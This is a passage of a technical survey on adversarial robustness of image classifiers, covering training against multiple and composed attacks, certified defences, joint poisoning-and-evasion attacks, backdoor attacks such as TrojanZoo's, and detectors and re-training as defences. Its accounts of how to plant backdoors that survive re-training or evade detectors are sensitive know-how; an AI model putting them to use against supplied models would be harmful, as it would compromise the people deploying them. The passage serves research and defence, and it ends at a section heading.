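A defender can train only on attacks that somebody has already thought of. Daniel Kang and colleagues tested adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in 2019, and Tramèr and Boneh summarise the result as a lack of robustness to any norm other than the one used in training. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues ran a wider test on CIFAR-10 with twelve attacks, eight of them from a collection by Max Kaufmann and colleagues. The table shows a selection. StAdv distorts the image by moving its pixels slightly, and ReColor shifts its colours.

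| Attack | Trained on L2, budget 0.5 | Trained on L∞, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| L2 | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| L∞ | 29.4% | 51.0% |
| StAdv | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| ReColor | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| Pixelation | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| Snow | 24.6% | 36.8% |
| Wood grain | 70.9% | 64.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 44.3% | 48.7% |
| Most damaging of the twelve for each image | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The average accuracies look respectable, but an attacker who can choose among the twelve attacks defeats both networks almost completely. The differences between rows partly reflect how strong the researchers made each attack. The comparison also doesn't include a network trained without adversarial examples, so it does not show how much of the accuracy under snow or wood grain came from adversarial training.

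Dai and colleagues found that penalizing how far a network's scores move under attack helped against some attacks left out of training. Training on L2 perturbations with a strong penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2%, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. In the test with all twelve attacks, they used half that penalty, and accuracy under the most damaging choice of attack rose only from 0.1% to 5.9%.

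### Choosing one change or combining several

So far the attacker has picked one kind of change for each image, and the set of all these options is called a union. An attacker can also combine changes, for example by rotating an image and then adding an L∞ change, which is called a composition. A classifier can resist every change in a union and still fail against a composition, as the linear classifier from the hand-worked example shows.

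Suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and gives a clean input a score of 1.0. An L∞ budget of 0.2 can lower the score by 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. An L1 budget of 0.4 lowers it most when the attacker uses it all on the value with the largest weight, for a loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Neither attack alone makes the score negative. If the attacker uses half of each budget, the loss is 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.75, which is less than from the L1 attack alone. But if the attacker uses both budgets in full, the score falls by 1.5, to −0.5, and the classifier is wrong.

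Tramèr and Boneh studied attackers who divide their effort between two kinds of perturbation. They proved that for a linear classifier, mixing two norms is never stronger than using the better one alone. Mixing an L∞ change with a rotation or shift, however, can be stronger than either alone. Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly. Letting the attacker mix L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, while mixing L∞ and spatial changes lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, mixing L∞ and spatial changes lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

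In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) argue that a real attacker need not divide a budget between perturbations. A robust classifier should resist the usual L∞ changes to a slightly rotated photograph, just as it should for any ordinary photograph. In their version of the toy task, the attacker can first swap the strong feature with a feature in another position, then make an L∞ change large enough to reverse the weak features. The number of positions available for the swap is an eighth of the number of features. They proved that no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy under this attack, even with unlimited training data, although one can exceed 99% on clean inputs.

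A linear classifier has a fixed weight for each position, so it can use the strong feature only by giving a large weight to the position where that feature normally appears. The swap puts a weak feature there, and the L∞ change then makes the weak features favor the wrong class. The proof does not cover deep networks, which could in principle learn to detect a feature after it has moved.

Rowe and colleagues tested deep networks on CIFAR-10 by training them with TRADES on different perturbation sets:

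| Changes used in training | Clean | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.9% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| The more damaging of L∞ and spatial | 84.7% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Spatial, then L∞ | 82.8% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| L∞, spatial or both, chosen at random | 83.7% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

Training on the union left the network vulnerable to the composition. A network trained only on compositions resisted them less well than one trained on a mixture. The inner attack may explain this. It tried ten random rotations and shifts, kept the one that changed the network's answer most, and ran PGD from there, although another rotation might have left the picture more vulnerable to PGD. Rowe and colleagues instead favor the mixture because it keeps training from concentrating too much on one kind of change. They found that the outputs of the network trained on the mixture varied less as the rotations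 and shifts grew.

### Searching over strength and order

An attacker who combines several kinds of change also has to choose their order. For a pixel with a value of 0.5, adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.3 for contrast gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) combined changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with an L∞ change. These six changes can be applied in 720 different orders, too many to try for every image.

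Their attack searches over strength and order together:

1. For each kind of change, it looks for the most damaging strength within a permitted range. For a rotation, this means taking PGD steps on a single number, the angle.
2. It represents the order as a table of probabilities, with a row for each place in the sequence and a column for each kind of change. Every row and every column adds up to 1.
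3. At each place in the sequence, it blends the images that the different changes would produce, weighted by these probabilities. The loss on the final blend varies smoothly with the table, so the attack can compute a gradient.
4. It adjusts the table to raise the loss, rescales the rows and columns so that they add up to 1 again, and converts the result into a definite order.

A network trained on L∞ changes classified 10.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the six changes came in random order, but only 3.7% when the attack chose the order by search.

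Hsiung and colleagues then used the composite attack as the inner attack in training, a method they call generalised adversarial training. Training from scratch was unstable, so they started from a network already trained on L∞ changes. The table gives accuracy under the composite attack with a chosen order of perturbations.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Five changes, without L∞ | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
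| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, generalised | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, generalised | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Training on L∞ perturbations roughly halved accuracy under changes in colour, lighting and rotation, compared with ordinary training. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this. On ImageNet, when the attacker combined all five changes, the L∞-trained network kept 14% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 27%. When the attacker changed only the hue, the two networks differed by 12.8 points, about as much as they did on clean images, so the harm beyond the loss of clean accuracy appeared only in combinations.

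Pang and colleagues studied interactions between different attack vectors. These results show a similar problem within a single vector, where defending against one change to the input makes another more effective.

Generalised training helped a great deal, but the network was trained and tested on the same six kinds of perturbation, so the result does not show that it would resist other kinds. Hsiung and colleagues also took the ten leading CIFAR-10 defences from a public leaderboard and ranked them under both AutoAttack and their own attack. The rank correlation was below 0.4, so a high place on the L∞ leaderboard was a poor predictor of robustness to combined perturbations.

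### Conflicts among many attacks

Interference between attacks complicates the obvious response of training on every known attack. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) assembled 21 attacks, three based on norms and 18 on other kinds of change, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. They measured the conflicts by fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network, already trained on L∞ changes, on individual attacks for three passes through the data each. They tested the network against the other attacks before and after each fine-tuning. Their detailed results cover eleven of the attacks.

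The effect of one attack on another depended on which was used for training. Fine-tuning on L∞ changes raised accuracy under L2 attacks by 7.7 points, but fine-tuning on L2 changes lowered accuracy under L∞ attacks by 10.5 points. Some attacks were useful for training in general. Fine-tuning on Gabor noise, a pattern of fine stripes, raised average accuracy across the eleven attacks by 6.5 points. Fine-tuning on JPEG compression lowered it by 9.0 points, and fine-tuning on wood grain lowered it by 10.8. Over all the pairs, the losses outweighed the gains.

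Fine-tuning lasted only three passes, and in some cases it lowered accuracy under the same attack used for training. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer training might prevent this, so the individual figures are probably weaker evidence of permanent conflicts than the overall pattern is.

They explain the losses by how far the weights move. Suppose fine-tuning on a new attack moves the weights a distance s. The change in the average loss over the old and new attacks is at most about

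−g · s · cos ψ + ½ · λ · s²

where g is the length of the average loss's gradient, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the new attack's gradient, and λ measures how sharply the average loss curves. With g = 1, ψ = 60° and λ = 4, a move of 0.1 gives −0.05 + 0.02 = −0.03, so the average loss falls. A move of 0.4 gives −0.2 + 0.32 = +0.12, so the formula no longer rules out a rise. When two attacks pull the weights in very different directions, cos ψ is small and only short moves are safe.

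Wang and colleagues therefore switch attacks frequently. Their method trains on one attack per batch. It favors attacks that, when trained on, have recently lowered the loss on themselves and on other attacks, with a bonus for those seldom used. On CIFAR-10, it raised a weighted average of robust accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8%. Choosing attacks at random with fixed probabilities gave 51.4%, and the 0.4-point gap is about as large as the variation between runs. The best average, 52.1%, came from a method that computes all 21 attacks for every batch and adjusts their gradients when they conflict, but it took about twenty times as long. Most of the benefit seems to come from varying the attacks rather than from choosing carefully among them.

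### Adding attacks over time

A defender may learn of a new attack after deploying a network and want to update it without retraining from scratch. Dai and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by training a network on L2 attacks, then fine-tuning it as StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks became known in turn.

Fine-tuning only on the newest attack made the network less robust to earlier ones. Fine-tuning on StAdv reduced its accuracy under L2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. Its accuracy under StAdv was then 54.5%, but this fell to 11.2% after fine-tuning on L∞ attacks and to 3.9% after fine-tuning on ReColor.

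To reduce the forgetting, Dai and colleagues used the penalty that had helped against attacks left out of training. They proved that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is at most

M · (D₁ + D₂) + a sampling error

where D₁ and D₂ are the average distances that each attack can move the network's scores, and M depends on the loss function. If neither attack can move the scores far, the two losses cannot differ much. The penalty resembles the stability term in TRADES, but it measures the straight-line distance between scores rather than the divergence between probabilities.

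The table shows accuracy after all four stages and the total training time.

| Attacks used at each update | StAdv | L∞ | Union of all four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 3.9% | 29.6% | 2.5% | 16.1 |
| Newest only, with penalty | 25.8% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 27.9 |
| One known attack per batch | 44.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 58.5% | 36.4% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
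| Most damaging known attack for each image | 57.5% | 37.8% | 36.0% | 26.8 |

Training on the old attacks helped much more than the penalty alone. The penalty improved both methods that used it, but roughly doubled the initial training time. Training on the most damaging known attack without a penalty took the same total time as the best method with a penalty and gave slightly higher union accuracy. However, the penalty makes each later update quicker, which matters if an attacker is already exploiting the weakness.

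Training from scratch on all four attacks with the maximum strategy reached a union accuracy of 37.4% but took 61 hours. Updating an existing network therefore sacrificed little robustness on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning.

### What a certificate covers

Every accuracy reported so far depends on the attacks that researchers tried. Certified defences instead prove that no change within a stated set can alter the network's answer. For the linear classifier above, the formula for the worst-case score already gives such a proof. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, the score cannot fall below 0.3, so no attack within that budget can succeed.

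In deep networks, one approach pushes the full range of possible values for each pixel through every layer and checks whether another class could win. This becomes expensive in large networks. Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. It adds random noise to an input many times, lets the network classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common class has a probability of at least p₁ and the runner-up at most p₂, then no change with an L2 norm below

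r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius r is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The probabilities are estimates from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

A certificate answers the complaint about ever stronger attacks, since a better search of the same set cannot defeat it, but it does not help against changes outside the set. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that certificates based on norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. For example, if a 32-by-32-pixel picture has alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this change has an L2 norm of 32, fifty times the radius of 0.64.

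Rowe and colleagues mention certificates for combinations of rotations and similar changes, so certification is not limited to norm-bounded perturbations. But each certificate covers only the set of perturbations its designers specified. Tramèr and Boneh noted that certified accuracy was well below the accuracy adversarial training achieved in tests, and they expected the gap to widen with several perturbation sets.

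Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate gives a distance within which the network's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. If an attacker has altered a picture of a stop sign so that the network calls it a speed-limit sign, the altered picture can also receive a certificate. A classifier that returned the same class for every input would always receive one. They warn that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to look for adversarial examples.

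People may misread a certificate as the objection says, but the narrower guarantee still holds. Suppose the altered picture has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker could change the original by at most 0.5. The original then lies within the certified distance, so the network would have given it the same answer. If that answer is wrong, either the attack did not cause the error or the attacker exceeded the assumed limit. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the certified distance, so the practical value of a certificate depends on whether the assumed limit is realistic.

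## Attacks that change the input and the model together

A certificate covers changes to the input while the weights stay fixed, so it gives no protection against an attacker who chose the weights. Attackers can do this because many developers download a network that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own task. An attacker who publishes such a network can prepare its weights in advance, then alter the inputs once a victim is using it. Pang and colleagues studied this attacker, and their experiments are the main evidence for the claim that the two attack vectors reinforce each other.

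### The joint objective

The attacker starts with an ordinary network, a set T of target inputs, and a wrong class t for each of them. The goal is to

minimise over θ in M: the average over x in T of [ minimum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, t) ]

S is the perturbation set, as before. M is the set of permitted models, whose answers on other inputs stay close to the original network's. Unlike in adversarial training, one attacker controls both the weights and the input and uses them to lower the loss on the wrong class.

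Pang and colleagues describe three aims for an attacker. Efficacy means the network gives each target input the class the attacker wants. Fidelity means the altered input still looks like the original. Specificity means the network treats all other inputs as it did before. An attacker cannot fully achieve all three, because making the network misclassify an input requires changing the input, which reduces fidelity, or changing the weights, which reduces specificity.

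Familiar attacks are special cases of the joint objective:

| Attack | Change to the input | Change to the model | Target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Any change in S | None | One |
| Poisoning without a trigger | None | Any change in M | One or more |
| Backdoor | The same trigger on every input | Any change in M | Many, all with the same target class |

The objective covers only targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Pang and colleagues leave attacks that aim for any error, and attackers who cannot see the weights, to later work.

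### Alternating between the input and the weights

The best input depends on the weights and the best weights depend on the input, so solving for both at once is difficult. Pang and colleagues first replace the two hard limits with penalties:

minimise over x′ and θ: L(θ, x′, t) + λ · (fidelity loss) + ν · (specificity loss)

The fidelity loss measures the change to the input, and the specificity loss measures how much the network's answers on other inputs have changed. The attacker sets λ and ν according to which cost matters more. For a single target image, the attack then alternates between two steps:

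1. With the weights fixed, it uses PGD to alter the image so that the loss on the wrong class falls.
2. With the altered image fixed, it retrains the network on the original training data mixed with copies of that image, labelled with the wrong class.

It usually settles in fewer than 20 rounds.

Pang and colleagues justify the second step with Danskin's theorem, as Mądry's group did for adversarial training. The argument is sounder here because, if several altered images tie for the lowest loss, reducing the loss on any one of them reduces the minimum, even if the loss on the others rises. In adversarial training, reducing the loss on one of several images tied for the highest loss may not reduce the maximum, which is why Latorre and colleagues could find a counterexample. Pang and colleagues' proof still assumes that the first step finds the image with the lowest loss, which PGD only approximates.

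### The leverage effect

For each of four datasets, Pang and colleagues drew 1,000 target images from the test set, assigned each a random wrong class, and measured specificity on the remaining test images. They compared the joint attack with versions that could change only the input or only the model. The table's last column gives the accuracy lost on other images when the attacker changed only the model and needed 90% confidence in the wrong class.

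| Dataset | Classes | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy lost, model-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 0.12 points |
| ImageNet subset | 20 | ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 3.83 points |
| Skin lesions | 7 | ResNet-101 | 88.2% | 1.62 points |
| Traffic signs | 43 | ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 0.27 points |

Both losses are fractions. A fidelity loss of 0.05 means the attacker changed the input 5% as much as an input-only attack would need to, and a specificity loss of 0.5 means the attack did half as much harm to other images as a model-only attack would.

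On all four datasets, accepting a small fidelity loss or specificity loss greatly reduced the other. On traffic signs, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.05 cut the specificity loss by more than 0.48. On CIFAR-10, accepting a specificity loss of 0.1 let the attacker reduce the change to the input by 37%. Pang and colleagues call this the leverage effect. It was strongest on traffic signs, and they suggest the network's high accuracy and the large number of classes may be the reason.

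The savings look larger as fractions than they do in points of accuracy. On traffic signs, the model-only attack lowered accuracy by only 0.27 points, so avoiding about half of that loss preserves 0.13 points. On CIFAR-10, the whole loss is 0.12 points, or about 11 of the 9,000 other test images. A victim would hardly notice that loss even without leverage. The effect matters more on the ImageNet subset, where the model-only attack did more damage. The measurements also include only successful attacks, so they don't show how often attacks succeed.

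### A spherical cap as a model of leverage

Pang and colleagues explain the effect with a geometric model of two classes. The target input lies at distance h from a flat decision boundary. An attacker who changes only the model has to push the boundary outwards until it reaches the input. The boundary cannot bend more sharply than a sphere of radius r, so the bulge is a spherical cap of height h. Every input inside the cap changes class, so if inputs are spread evenly there, the specificity loss is proportional to the cap's volume.

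Now suppose the attacker first moves the input a fraction z of the way to the boundary. The bulge only has to reach a height of (1 − z)h. In d dimensions, the fraction of the specificity loss that remains is

R(z) = ∫₀ᵃ sinᵈ(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᵇ sinᵈ(t) dt

where a = arccos(1 − (1 − z)h/r) and b = arccos(1 − h/r). The attacker has paid a fidelity loss of z and saved 1 − R(z) in specificity, so the ratio of saving to cost is (1 − R(z))/z. Pang and colleagues proved that this ratio is greater than 1 for every z between 0 and 1 when there is more than one dimension.

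A shortcut that they do not give shows where the effect comes from. When a cap of height u is small compared with the sphere, its base has a radius of about √(2ru). The base has d − 1 dimensions, so its size is proportional to u^((d−1)/2). Multiplying by the height gives a volume proportional to u^((d+1)/2), and therefore

R(z) ≈ (1 − z)^((d+1)/2)

With d = 50 and z = 0.1, this is 0.9^25.5, or about 7%. The attacker avoids 93% of the specificity loss while incurring 10% of the fidelity loss, a ratio of about 9. The approximation remains fairly accurate for larger caps. If the cap is half as high as the sphere's radius, the exact integrals give a remaining specificity loss of 14%, a ratio of 8.6.

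The leverage comes almost entirely from the number of dimensions, d. Moving the input 10% of the way reduces the specificity loss by 10% when d = 1, which is no leverage, and by 44% when d = 10.

The shortcut can also be compared with the measurements. On traffic signs, a fidelity loss of 0.05 left a specificity loss of at most about 0.52, which corresponds to a d of about 25. On CIFAR-10, a fidelity loss of 0.63 left a specificity loss of 0.1, or a d of only about 4. If d were 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, moving the input 1% of the way would remove nearly all of the specificity loss.

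This comparison is rough, because the model has two classes and uses L2 distances, while the experiments had up to 43 classes and measured L∞ changes, but it suggests that the effective dimension is much lower than the pixel count. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which would explain part of the difference. The boundary of a retrained network may also be shaped very differently from a sphere.

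The assumption of evenly spread inputs is probably less of a problem. Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes lie well apart, so there may be fewer images near the boundary than deeper inside a class. If the density rises in proportion to the distance from the old boundary, the exponent in the shortcut increases by 1, which makes leverage slightly stronger. But if images come in isolated clumps, the cap may contain no other images, and the attacker then has no specificity loss to reduce. The model therefore gives good reason to expect leverage but is poor at predicting its size.

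### The amplification effect

The second effect, which Pang and colleagues call the amplification effect, is that a joint attack makes the wrong class much more probable than either separate attack does at the same level of loss. On skin lesions, the input-only attack gave the wrong class an average probability of about 0.25 with a fidelity loss of 0.2, and the model-only attack reached about 0.4 with a specificity loss of 0.2. The joint attack, with both losses at 0.2, reached more than 0.8. On every dataset, the joint attack could reach a probability of 1 with suitable settings, while the separate attacks stayed below 0.9 even at the maximum loss.

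The cap model makes the same prediction. With d = 50, an attacker who can move an input only 10% of the way to the boundary fails with that change alone, but can succeed by also changing the model in a way that does 7% of the usual harm.

Pang and colleagues describe the combined effect as much greater than the sum of its parts. The skin-lesion figures do not quite establish this, because probabilities do not add. Suppose the original network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. Changing the input raises the odds to 1 to 3, a factor of 6.3, and changing the model raises them to 2 to 3, a factor of 12.7. If the two factors multiply, the odds become 4.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.81. Two changes that do not interact on the odds scale could therefore produce the measured result. The starting probability of 0.05 is an assumption, and an average over 1,000 images may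 not behave like a single image, but the example shows why the comparison needs another control. The joint attacker also has two budgets, one for the input and one for the model, while each of the other attackers has only one.

A better control is an attacker who changes both the input and the model but prepares the two changes separately. TrojanNN, an older backdoor attack, is close to this. It first designs a trigger that activates neurons that ordinary images rarely activate, then trains the network to respond to it. Pang and colleagues built a version that alternates between improving the trigger and retraining the network. On traffic signs, with triggers of the same size and transparency, their version's attack success rate was 39 points higher than TrojanNN's. The two attacks also choose their triggers by different criteria, so joint optimisation may not explain the whole gain.

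*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), by largely the same group, made a cleaner comparison. It tested eight backdoor attacks on a common platform, including three versions of the basic BadNets attack, which used a fixed trigger, a trigger optimised beforehand, and a trigger optimised together with the model. Joint optimisation worked best. With a 90% transparent trigger, it raised the attack success rate by more than 60 points over the fixed trigger.

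In the same study, the joint attack succeeded on 99.7% of CIFAR-10 images with a one-pixel trigger. Many poisoned networks have a single fixed pixel that fools them on nearly every image, but clean networks do not, so the change to the model makes an otherwise harmless change to the input effective. This is stronger evidence of amplification than the skin-lesion figures, though it applies specifically to backdoors.

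### Adversarial re-training of a poisoned network

Amplification matters for adversarial training if an attacker can prepare a network so that the defence no longer works. Pang and colleagues tested this by applying adversarial training to networks that the joint attack had poisoned. They then attacked the re-trained networks with PGD and with the altered images that the joint attack had produced before re-training. The largest changes they allowed differed greatly, as the table shows on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

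| Dataset | PGD | Joint attack | PGD's budget relative to the joint attack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 15 times |
| ImageNet subset | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| Skin lesions | 0.03 | 0.001 | 30 times |
| Traffic signs | 0.03 | 0.03 | Equal |

Adversarial re-training greatly improved resistance to PGD. On skin lesions, PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time even when allowed changes of up to 0.03, while the joint attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time with changes of at most 0.001. Pang and colleagues describe the joint attack's limit as two orders of magnitude smaller, but the limits in their table differ by a factor of 30. They concluded that re-training is "in general ineffective" against the joint attack.

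The result is striking, particularly because the attacker did not adapt the images to the re-trained network. But a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Image files normally store whole numbers, so saving the picture could erase the change. With a change this small, the attacker is in effect submitting the original picture to a network prepared to misclassify it. The result is good evidence that poisoning can survive re-training, but weaker evidence that the change to the input made the attack succeed.

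Such poisoning might survive adversarial training because the training mainly corrects the network around the images it trains on, and the target images came from the test set. Wrong answers in a small region around one unfamiliar image may never affect the training loss.

The attacker also supplied the network, knew its weights, and chose both the pictures and the wrong answers, and the defender began re-training from the poisoned weights. A defender who discarded those weights and trained from scratch on clean data would remove this attacker's control over the model. Training from scratch on poisoned data is a separate problem. The experiment therefore shows only that adversarial training may fail to undo earlier tampering. Adversarial training still helped against ordinary adversarial examples, as intended, since PGD did much worse against the re-trained networks.

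### Backdoors that re-training removes

The later study, *TrojanZoo*, limits the conclusion further. Pang and colleagues applied adversarial re-training to backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, using seven PGD steps and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. They compared it with fine-pruning, which removes rarely used neurons and then trains the network a little more. The table shows the attack success rate for four of the eight attacks. The latent backdoor is designed to survive when a victim adapts the network to a new task.

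| Attack | No defence | After fine-pruning | After adversarial re-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.3% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| TrojanNN | 99.9% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| Latent backdoor | 100.0% | 72.4% | 9.9% |
| Joint attack | 100.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |

Fine-pruning left the joint attack largely intact. Adversarial re-training was effective against it, cutting its success rate by 89.7 points to about the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. However, re-training lowered clean accuracy by 11.4 points on the network with the joint backdoor, compared with 0.4 points for fine-pruning.

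The two studies tested different forms of the joint attack. In the first, each target image had its own small change and its own wrong class. In the second, one trigger had to work on every image, so the network needed a general rule connecting the trigger to the target class. Attacking any training image could reveal that rule, and retraining would then weaken it.

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found evidence for this mechanism. They ran untargeted adversarial attacks on a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, which classified more than 40% of the altered images as the backdoor's target class. A clean network's results were spread almost evenly over the classes. The backdoored network's internal features for the altered images also resembled its features for images containing the trigger. For BadNets, the average distance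 between these two sets of features in the last convolutional layer was 0.97, compared with 2.09 between adversarial examples made for the backdoored network and those made for a clean one.

The inner attack therefore tends to find the backdoor even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Training on the resulting images with their correct labels works much like training on correctly labeled triggered images, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. Niu and colleagues did this with a clean sample about 5% the size of the training set, then fine-tuned the network on the unaltered images to recover accuracy. The success rates of five backdoor attacks fell from at least 98.9% to between 0.5% and 1.4%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. They did not test the joint attack, but their results show that a connection between the two attack vectors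 can also help the defender.

A backdoor's internal structure may make it easy for an inner attack to find. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examined 33 backdoored networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. For each network, they computed the average difference between the internal activations for images with and without the trigger, then removed that direction from the weights. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The method requires the trigger, so it is useful for studying backdoors but is not a practical defence. They also cite earlier work in which adversarial examples reactivated the backdoors of repaired networks, so a low success rate for the original trigger does not prove that a repair has removed the backdoor.

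Attackers can also adapt to adversarial re-training. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang and colleagues modified the joint attack by adversarially training the poisoned network before handing it over. Because the network was already robust, re-training had little left to correct, and the backdoor survived much better. Re-training is therefore not a reliable way to clean a supplied network when the supplier expects this defence, though a defender could still discard the weights.

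### A combined detector

Pang and colleagues found that an attacker can balance changes to the input and the model to evade detectors that look for only one kind of change. They therefore combined two existing detectors to examine both the input and the model.

Neural Cleanse examines the network. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that would send images of other classes there, and an unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. STRIP examines the input. It blends a suspicious image with an ordinary one and checks how certain the network is about the result. If a trigger is present, the network usually still chooses the target class with confidence. The combined detector works as follows:

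1. It uses Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a likely trigger from the network.
2. It adds this trigger to an ordinary image.
3. It blends the result with the suspicious input in several different proportions.
4. It measures how much the network's certainty varies across the blends.

If the suspicious input contains a trigger, every blend contains at least one strong trigger, so the network's confidence stays high. If the input is clean, the network's confidence is high only when the ordinary image with the added trigger makes up most of the blend, so it varies more.

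The combined detector did slightly better than STRIP alone against the joint version of TrojanNN, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The gain was smallest for small triggers and stayed below 0.2 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses triggers or raises false alarms. The combined detector did worse than STRIP alone against the original TrojanNN attack. Pang and colleagues think the combined detector has to compromise between two criteria, which helps only when the attacker has optimised against both.

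The joint attack had been optimised to evade both Neural Cleanse and STRIP, so this was a hard test, and it covered only one way of combining one pair of detectors. The small gain shows that adding a second detector is not always enough, but not that defences against both vectors must fail.

### Later joint attacks

Few researchers followed up the question at first. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey of data poisoning, found only a few studies that examined poisoning and attacks on inputs together, and concluded that little was known about how poisoning interacts with other attacks.

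The most useful later test is in *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023), which examines attacks on graph neural networks. These models classify items partly by their links to other items. In a network of scientific papers, for example, the links are citations and the classes are subjects. The attacker does not supply the model, but adds or removes links before training and again when the model is in use. They know the model's design but can only query the trained version.

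This experiment avoids one weakness of the earlier amplification test by giving every attacker the same total budget, 5% of the links. The combined attacker uses half before training and half afterwards. The table shows accuracy after each attack for two common network designs, GCN and GAT, on two datasets.

| Network and dataset | No attack | Change at use only | Change before training only | Both |
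|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, PubMed | 78% | 41% | 12% | 3% |
| GCN, Cora | 78% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| GAT, PubMed | 73% | 38% | 41% | 20% |
| GAT, Cora | 69% | 22% | 48% | 29% |

On PubMed, splitting the budget between changes before training and changes at use was clearly better for the attacker than putting it all into one. With GCN, changes at use alone left 53% of the original accuracy, and changes before training alone left 15%. If these effects were independent, using both at full strength would leave 8% of the original accuracy, or about 6% in absolute terms. The combined attack left 3% with only half the budget for each, which is good evidence that the two kinds of change reinforce each other.

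The last row is an exception. Against GAT on Cora, an attacker who put the whole budget into changes at use did more damage than one who split it. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that the number of items under attack matters, because altering many items individually at use uses much of the budget, while a change before training can affect them all. PubMed is the largest of their datasets and has the smallest share of labelled training items, which makes poisoning especially effective.

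The combined attack has two versions. The sequential version poisons the data first and attacks the inputs later, without planning for the second stage. The joint version simulates the later attack while choosing the poison. The results for the combined attack come from whichever version did more damage, so they do not show how much coordination adds beyond having access at both times.

Other researchers have adopted the alternating procedure. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) updates the trigger and the model in turn, for conventional deep networks and vision transformers. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model from a restricted class of networks can secretly gain the ability to find far stronger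 adversarial examples than anyone else can.

Defences designed for both vectors are rarer. *Defense against Joint Poison and Evasion Attacks* (2024) describes one for a power system, where an attacker may interfere with both the training data and the later measurements. The method nests one training problem inside another. The inner problem is to fit a model that resists poisoned data, and the outer problem is to test how well that model withstands altered inputs and adjust the inner training to improve it. Like a joint attacker, the defender considers both attacks together when optimising. The method has so far been developed only for a linear model.

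## Adversarial training on data that contains a backdoor

A defender who discards a suspect network and trains a new one still needs training data, which often comes from the web. If an attacker has put triggers into some of the images, adversarial training could help, because it teaches a network to keep its prediction the same when the input changes, and adding a trigger changes the input. It could also hurt, because it makes the network rely on patterns that small perturbations cannot erase, and many triggers are such patterns.

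### A weak backdoor that adversarial training strengthens

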